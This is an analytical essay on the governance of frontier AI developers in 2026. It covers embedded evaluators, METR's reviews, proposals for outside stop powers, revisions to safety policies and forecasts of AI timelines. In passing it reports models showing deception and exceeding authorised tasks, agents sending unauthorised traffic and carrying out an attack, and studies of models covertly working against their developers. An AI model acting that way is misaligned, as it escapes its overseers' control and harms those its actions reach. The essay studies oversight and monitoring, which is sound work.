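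OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision is the clearest evidence from these months that a developer would give up a product for safety, although a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI may have lost only a few weeks, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

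Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. It scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, where the previous record was 169. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company told investors that it would keep its promise on evaluators but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

A few days before the Fable release, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* dates the underlying data to between mid-August and late October, so they would show little of any slowdown that began after Amodei's essay. Still, the data, the prospectus and the November releases give no sign that a slowdown had begun.

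### What an embedded evaluator can see and publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with employee-like access. Outside testers have mostly had to judge a model by asking it questions, often near the end of its development. An embedded evaluator can also look at how the company trained the model, read incident reports and ask engineers what worries them. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners have desks inside the largest banks because the banks know their own risks better than anyone else.

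The terms differ a great deal between the two companies:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they examine | Risk levels, incidents and the company's practices | A set task for each, such as one large training run |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, data, documents and staff, but not internal Slack |
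| Who can change their reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Power to stop training or a release | None | None |

Anthropic initially sought stricter terms. Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Those secrets can also matter for judging a model's risk, so even a company that cuts a passage only to protect them can remove what readers most need.

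Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as still off limits. METR can object publicly to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing the redacted contents.

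Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. In return, the team accepts binding confidentiality terms and does not share its work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR is in an unusually strong position because it is funded by donations and has years of experience that few organisations can match. It takes no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models. Less established evaluators are in a weaker position. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, is in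 that tier.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. A six-person Apollo team has four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to check OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

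None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Amodei had put first among an embedded evaluator's duties.

The rules on conversations with staff could also keep a problem hidden. If an engineer tells Apollo about an incident that OpenAI has not disclosed, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo must also bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches Apollo without prior approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

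OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House document. That document asks for independent assessment and is much easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

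OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak now says OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back" the promise of employee-like access. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who saw them may be less willing to volunteer information to an assessor.

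### What METR's access has produced

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk claims before the summer's crisis expanded the practice. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument about the risks of automated research and expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response.

On October 20 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It attributed much less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

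This matters a great deal to outsiders, because the risk may stay low as models improve if good safeguards are keeping it low, but every new model weakens the reassurance if the reason is limited ability. Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned that the withheld evidence was unfavourable without seeing it. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the new arrangement probably contributed little to it.

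In a less encouraging case, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's November study of how fast the company was improving its models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis would help readers judge how long the acceleration could continue. METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times. It cautioned that the gain might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

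Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the study, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Outsiders could not have made that argument without the study, but if Anthropic disagrees, METR can only repeat it.

### Who can order a stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of giving outsiders some control over a developer. The developer can publish who inside the company may stop a training run or a release, and record who made each major decision. It can sign a contract that lets an outsider order a stop. A legislature can also give that power to a public body. A company could publish this information on its own as soon as next week, but a contract needs another party's agreement. A law also binds companies that would never have signed such a contract.

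By this standard, the access contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed omit the most important clause. The paper argues that bank supervisors are effective because the bank does not pay them, they have a known series of steps from asking a question to issuing an order, and they can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. METR meets the condition on pay but has no power to give orders.

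Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could halt a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of compute
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so no developer would have to slow down alone. This would address the reason Anthropic gives investors for not acting by itself. A developer facing a very expensive stop could still leave the agreement, so the paper treats a contract as preparation for a law.

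OpenAI can halt a job within 35 seconds, so some of the technical means for a halt already exist. No outsider can order one, although the European Commission can restrict a model within Europe.

A regulator may not use the powers it has. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would also need to know what evidence justifies a stop. METR spent weeks with non-public material, and its conclusion was a best guess. If a supervisor stopped a company whenever it could not rule out misalignment, it might never let anyone train a large model, but waiting for proof might mean never acting.

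The paper's most practical suggestion is that developers publish how long they take to build each model and how long an independent team takes to check it. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in developers keeping such records, but publishing the two figures would take a developer very little effort.

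### Why the companies changed course

The breach best explains OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped training in July, well before Coxon resigned or Amodei published his essay, and stopped again in September after another model had reached the internet. Losing control of its own systems gave it reason to check them without outside campaigning. It also knew that regulators, customers and reporters would ask what it had done, so the incident created some of the outside pressure.

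Public pressure probably did more to produce the promises about evaluators. Amodei published his essay three days after Coxon's warning reached the press, during what Berkowitz calls a surge of public and congressional outrage. Berkowitz adds that the essay was not necessarily a direct response, and Amodei had signed the petition two months earlier. Pressure may have affected when he made the promise and how firm it was more than it changed his opinion.

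Public pressure does not explain why Anthropic gave evaluators better terms than OpenAI did. OpenAI was under more pressure, since its agents had carried out the attack and California sued it on the day it signed with its four assessors. The lawsuit may have made OpenAI warier of letting outsiders read internal messages that a court might later request. The difference more likely comes from what each company's leaders wanted and what each stood to gain.

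Amodei's critics doubt that his beliefs explain much of Anthropic's conduct. In an exchange quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's giant compute deals, its decision to drop a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered by listing decisions that disadvantaged Anthropic, including delaying Mythos, accepting the clash with the Pentagon and supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

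Those decisions cost money, and marketing is unlikely to explain them all. But the argument about staying at the frontier also gives Anthropic a safety reason to do most of what an ambitious competitor would do anyway, so outsiders can't easily test that argument.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. An industry-wide slowdown could protect the leader's position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya went further and accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also notes the tension between asking for restraint and raising capital to build more capable systems.

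A company acting from commercial interest would make small sacrifices alone but large ones only if its rivals did too. A sincere company that feared being overtaken would do the same, so Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone is poor evidence of its motives. Sacrifices that rivals do not match are more informative. For example, OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic gave METR access that led to an embarrassing review six days before Anthropic's prospectus became public.

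### A window that incidents reopen

In June 2026 neither company had promised outsiders ongoing employee-level access, but by mid-October one had provided it. Outsiders' influence did not steadily decline over that period, and a single incident seems to have given them more influence than years of argument had.

They gained access and information but no control over the pace of development, and a second incident of the same size might not give them that control either. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly four months after the breach, knowing the company did not intend to slow down alone.

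Faster development also makes each new chance less useful. OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs of trouble. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they advance as much in two months as they used to in four. A campaign that needs six months to turn an incident into a rule would then face models that had made a year's progress at the earlier pace.

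Waiting for incidents also means relying on ones alarming enough to change minds but mild enough to survive. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. Someone also has to notice the incident and tell the public. Embedded evaluators could help, since they may read internal incident reports and find a problem that the company has missed or would rather keep quiet. The access METR won this autumn could therefore give outsiders an earlier warning next time, unless Anthropic withdraws it first.

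### Whether worried staff should leave

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Skilled people who stay make a developer faster whatever they think about risk, and their presence reassures recruits and customers that someone responsible is in charge. Resigning also gets attention that an internal memo does not. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, credits Coxon with the tipping point in the public debate.

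Public resignations may lose their effect. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in early October, called the company's safety culture broken, and admitted that announcements like his had become "something of a cliché". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, but nothing on the scale of the September promises followed.

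Employees who stay at a developer can still speak about the risks. Hubinger's estimate of the risk was as alarming as anything Coxon said, and it came from someone with continuing knowledge of Anthropic's models. If all the worried employees resign, less worried people will run the safety tests and decide what to show the evaluators. Anthropic's employees also have votes that could settle a dispute between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

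Whether it is better to stay or resign depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable can do little for safety by staying, and resigning would slow the company a little. Someone who investigates incidents or works with outside assessors may be hard to replace, as Korbak's case suggests. For both, threatening to resign will become less effective as AI takes over research work. Signing a petition demands less of employees than staying or resigning, but when senior managers sign too, the company has nothing to concede.

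### Political will or better research

Some campaigners think political will is scarcer than research. They argue that researchers have already proposed dozens of useful precautions, and that developers skip many of them because competitors would gain and no one makes them act. Most officials have hardly discussed loss of control with anyone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard to prevent one as it does today, and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. Both figures are guesses, and Greenblatt has since reduced the estimated benefit, but on this view governments could remove much of the risk by using what researchers already know.

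People who make this argument often run advocacy groups, which would gain from more advocacy funding. Critics add that raising the alarm without a specific request can backfire by drawing new companies into the race or producing bad rules.

The events of 2026 support the campaigners' view of the pace of development. The heads of the leading companies said publicly that progress was too fast, and hundreds of their own employees asked for the means to slow it. Developers kept going because none would slow down alone, and the US and Chinese governments refused to make them slow down together.

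The bigger obstacle to deciding which models to stop is the state of research on testing them. Alex Mallen, also at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to get test results that apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described attempts to evaluate whole groups of interacting models as "a mess". METR had the same difficulty in its October review, despite far better access. Even if a government became willing to block dangerous models, it would need better tests than METR had, before the model was ready.

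Campaigners can prepare for that moment before the research is finished. For a few days in September, the companies were willing to promise almost anything, but the most specific proposal in front of them was a desk for an evaluator. Campaigners could have a contract ready for the next incident that gives an outside supervisor power to stop a few named actions and takes effect only when enough developers have signed.

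## Whether early influence lasts

A contract or rule that campaigners win after an incident helps only if it still affects developers when transformative AI arrives. The case for acting early rests partly on path dependence, the idea that early events narrow what can happen later. If they do, a small effort now could achieve more than a large one in 2029. Economists have argued for forty years about how often path dependence occurs.

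### From keyboards to institutions

The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He traced the QWERTY keyboard layout to typewriters of the 1870s, whose metal arms tended to jam. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. Jamming later stopped being a problem, but by then nobody could gain much by switching alone. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival layout, Dvorak, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time typing.

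W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful to everyone as more people use it. Suppose A's fans value it 5 points more than B, and each existing user adds 1 point to a technology's value (the numbers are invented). Once B has six more users than A, even A's fans choose B, and A never recovers. The chance order of the first few buyers can therefore decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one.

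Political arrangements may be harder to change than market ones, as the political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Customers can switch to a better product one at a time, but most laws bind everyone. Voters struggle to trace a bad result to the policy that caused it, and politicians may leave office before a slow reform shows benefits. People with power can also write rules that keep them in power, and lawmakers often deliberately make institutions hard to change.

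The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is rare. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found the Navy evidence for the Dvorak keyboard weak, and noted that August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. A 1956 government test found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they point out that many outcomes depend on early events without being worse than the alternatives, and that people regret others only in hindsight. They count lock-in as a failure only if people knew of a better option, could have reached it and still did not. They expect this to be unusual because someone can normally profit by fixing it.

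The race between AI developers could be one of the unusual cases. If a slower pace would benefit all of them, Liebowitz and Margolis would expect them to strike a deal, but competition law and opposition from the US and Chinese governments stand in the way.

### An urn of safety and speed

A game shows how much timing can matter. An urn starts with one "safety" ball and one "speed" ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same kind, and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw makes that kind of ball more likely to be drawn next time, much as one company's practice may spread when others copy it.

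If s of the n balls are safety balls, the expected share of safety balls after the next draw is:

(s ÷ n) × (s + 1) ÷ (n + 1) + (1 − s ÷ n) × s ÷ (n + 1) = s ÷ n

The expected share therefore stays at its current value, however long the game lasts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the expected final safety share is 50%. If an outside actor adds one safety ball before the first draw, the expected share rises to two out of three, or 67%. If the actor instead adds that ball when the urn holds 50 of each colour, the expected share rises by only about half a point, to 51 out of 101. Raising it to 67% then would take 50 extra safety balls.

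Outside influence can fail even when it is well timed. In a simple model, an urn starts with two balls, one standing for speed and one of another colour, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Speed's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Adding one more ball of the other colour at the start cuts the chance that speed ends with a majority from a half to a quarter.

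Now suppose a shock empties the urn and the game restarts with one ball of each colour. The shock could be a change of government, a merger or an accident that makes everyone rethink. The early gain is lost, and a ball added after the shock raises the expected share by 17 points, just as it would have at the beginning.

An actor with only one ball has to guess how likely a shock is. If the chance is p, adding the ball now is worth 16.7 × (1 − p) points. Keeping it until after a shock, or until the urn holds 50 of each if no shock comes, is worth 16.7 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 49%, so acting early is better if a shock is less likely than that. This calculation overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the actor notices the shock and responds before anyone else does.

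Nobody has measured how strongly one developer's choices influence the next developer's. Amodei describes one possible route, recruitment, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled staff are scarce.

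### When early action has no advantage

Path dependence favours early action only if developers' habits are still forming and will be hard to change later. If competition and capital have already set those habits, a campaigner who starts in 2026 will have little influence over them. If developers can easily undo their choices, an early win gives little lasting advantage, because outsiders have to defend it every year.

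These possibilities should leave different evidence. If the path is open and choices last, developers should keep early promises even when they become inconvenient. If competition has set the path, developers should drop promises that put them at a disadvantage and cite their rivals as the reason. If choices are easy to undo, developers should often revise their promises, sometimes strengthening them and sometimes weakening them. Developers have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, which is long enough to test all three possibilities.

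### Nine versions of one safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind from a frontier developer. It consisted of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause. By July 2026 it had published nine versions, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records:

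| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets capability levels, the safeguards each one requires, and a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Makes testing and safeguard rules more flexible; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds new thresholds; drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires the next level of security to stop sophisticated insiders |
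| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine the threshold for automated research; give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers |

The promise to pause lasted 29 months. A promise made today that lasted as long would expire in May 2029.

The commitment had also weakened before Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund trace the history of its escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

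Many people had not understood the promise as conditional. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled that Anthropic employees had never described it as depending on what rivals did. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. This loss of trust could make it harder for developers to agree on a slowdown, since each would have to believe the others' promises.

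Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also doubted that some of the strongest safeguards were possible without government help.

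Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, find another reason persuasive. Anthropic had an incentive to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive pause. Williams and Freund think an honest, weaker policy is better than a strict one that the company would not follow, but they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adopting the new reports.

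Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. The rewritten policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate most AI research until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have that evidence.

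So far, competition seems to have already set this path. But Anthropic then slowed down even though no promise required it to. On November 30, 2026, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur) reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

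Anthropic announced the six-week delay only weeks after telling investors that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The delay is the best evidence that competition does not completely determine what the company does. But it is short, and Amodei considers six weeks substantial when rivals are a few months behind, which suggests he thinks one company can give up little time alone. Anthropic could end the delay as freely as it began it, so the announcement gives outsiders little to rely on next year.

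### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House collected eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including security testing and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For securing model weights, the average was only 17%.

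A company might protect its weights well but publish little about how, because the details could help thieves. The 17% therefore reflects how little outsiders can check, as well as how little companies may have done. Companies can easily let a promise lapse when nobody can check whether they are keeping it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Anthropic promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its own promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that second commitment.

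*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks by then, using 65 criteria based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising for such a young industry, but most of the companies could promise far more just by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had promised on each criterion would score 54%.

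Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened parts of them without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies and to let outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" notify them, and it had dropped the promise of outside testing. Google DeepMind first said it would update its safety case for a model as testing and threats changed, but later said it might do so if it found this necessary.

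Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the documents, and a company could improve its practice while loosening its wording. They also assigned the scores by judgement. Still, vaguer wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, which was much of the reason for publishing a framework.

In September 2026, six companies signed the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on monitoring and outside audits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it also calls for an independent board committee to oversee this work, and President Trump called it morally binding. The 2023 commitments were also voluntary, so the average score of 52% on those is a reasonable starting point for guessing how well companies will keep the new ones.

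### What outlasted the promises

Some effects of the early promises have survived. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing it to build classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and kept them when it dropped the promise to pause. By then, engineers had done the difficult work, and keeping a working safeguard was much less of a burden than pausing would have been. Some other companies built similar classifiers.

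The idea of a safety framework also spread quickly from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the frameworks informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. On this view, a promise can have a lasting effect even if the company later breaks it, provided that lawmakers have copied it by then.

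But lawmakers copied the requirement to have a framework and left out the promise to pause. Companies can also separate their legal duties from their ambitions. Anthropic, for example, has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under laws such as SB 53. A regulator enforcing that document might have no power over a promise that appears only in the scaling policy.

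Some later changes went in outsiders' favour. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows its external reviewers to publish their concerns, including about the company's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also reports that the company met one of its new safety goals early. It finished building an internal method for breaking its own weapons safeguards in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The company chose the goal and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than keeping a promise it had come to regret would be.

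The record therefore fits different theories for different kinds of promise. Competition weakened the promise that could have stopped a company from building its next model. Less demanding commitments, such as reports and staff channels for raising concerns, changed often and sometimes improved. Safeguards lasted best once companies had built them or legislatures had required similar ones.

### How hard each kind of influence is to reverse

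Outsiders who want their influence to last should ask what a developer would have to do to undo it. The forms below run roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse:

| Form of influence | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A change of plan | OpenAI disbanded the team behind its 20% compute pledge within a year |
| Voluntary safety policy | Board approval and a new published version | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
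| Working safeguard | Engineering work, and an explanation to those who notice | Anthropic's weapons classifiers survived the 2026 rewrite |
| Agreement with a government | The other side's consent | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general |
| Law | A new law or a successful court challenge | California's SB 53 |
| Control written into a company's charter | Usually the consent of those who hold control | The Anthropic founders' special share |
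| Published information | Nothing can undo it | METR's October review of Anthropic's risk claims |

This order is a judgement, and some cases may not fit it. A company can keep a safeguard but make it less strict; for example, newer Anthropic models intervene less often on biology questions. Congress could also override several state laws in one vote, and a company might hesitate for years to abandon a popular pledge.

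Campaigners have mostly won the kinds of influence that are easiest to reverse. The arrangements that secure money and control are much harder to reverse, including the founders' share and the compute contracts that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel. As a result, developers can undo many of the influences that favor safety but few of those that favor speed. An early campaign that ends in a pledge may therefore achieve less than a later one that ends in a law.

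Published information is an exception because it is permanent and fairly quick to obtain. If a company cancels an evaluator's access, readers still know what was in the reports already published. But each new model makes a report less relevant, so it has to influence lawmakers or customers soon.

### The cost of fixing rules early

If early rules last, bad ones would last too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

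Several rules in Anthropic's first policy might have caused problems later if they had been law. The policy required full tests every three months, and the company later said this led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It called for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and a dangerous threshold, but researchers could not measure that buffer with confidence. It also set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but the company then decided that this level did not call for the stricter safeguards.

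Anthropic benefits from looser rules, so its view that the old ones were too rigid deserves some scepticism. In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and responded by doubling the interval between rounds to six months. That may have produced better tests, but it also gave the company twice as long to work on a model between them. The changes to its thresholds for automated AI research are easier to defend. Anthropic has changed these in five of its eight revisions, which suggests that nobody could have written a good threshold in 2023.

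Waiting may not solve the problem either. Collingridge assumed that knowledge would arrive eventually, though late, but Anthropic describes a harder situation with biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet those tests cannot show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

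Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI companies, this means separating what people already know how to do from what they are still learning. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would score 75%. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long experience with risk officers, internal audits and board committees, yet seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the best practices combined would score only 39%.

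Outsiders can reasonably try to make the governance rules permanent now, because a company will need someone with the authority to challenge its executives whatever its models do. Test methods and danger thresholds should stay easier to change, but the difficulty is deciding who gets to change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a revision also needed an outside body's approval, Anthropic could still correct a bad threshold, but it could not raise one just because its next model was about to cross it.

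## How uncertainty about AI timelines affects the argument

Even a safety rule that no developer can undo is useless if transformative AI arrives before the rule takes effect. Outsiders therefore need to estimate how long they have, but serious forecasts range from next year to 2050.

### What the forecasts are about

Few forecasters give a date for transformative AI itself. Most give one for a capability they expect to bring it about, and different capabilities could arrive years apart.

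The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually every task, so it could automate all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, is a little less confident and puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below half.

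Others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each defines differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting world events. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's AGI has to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

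Company leaders tend to expect faster progress. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports Amodei's projection at Davos in January. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives an estimate from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the odds on the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | Within 6 to 12 months |
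| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
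| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI, with a limit on cost | Median of 2050 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions, since AI that can do a job may be too expensive to use for it. They also differ because the panel answered in April and May, before evidence from inside Anthropic appeared in the autumn.

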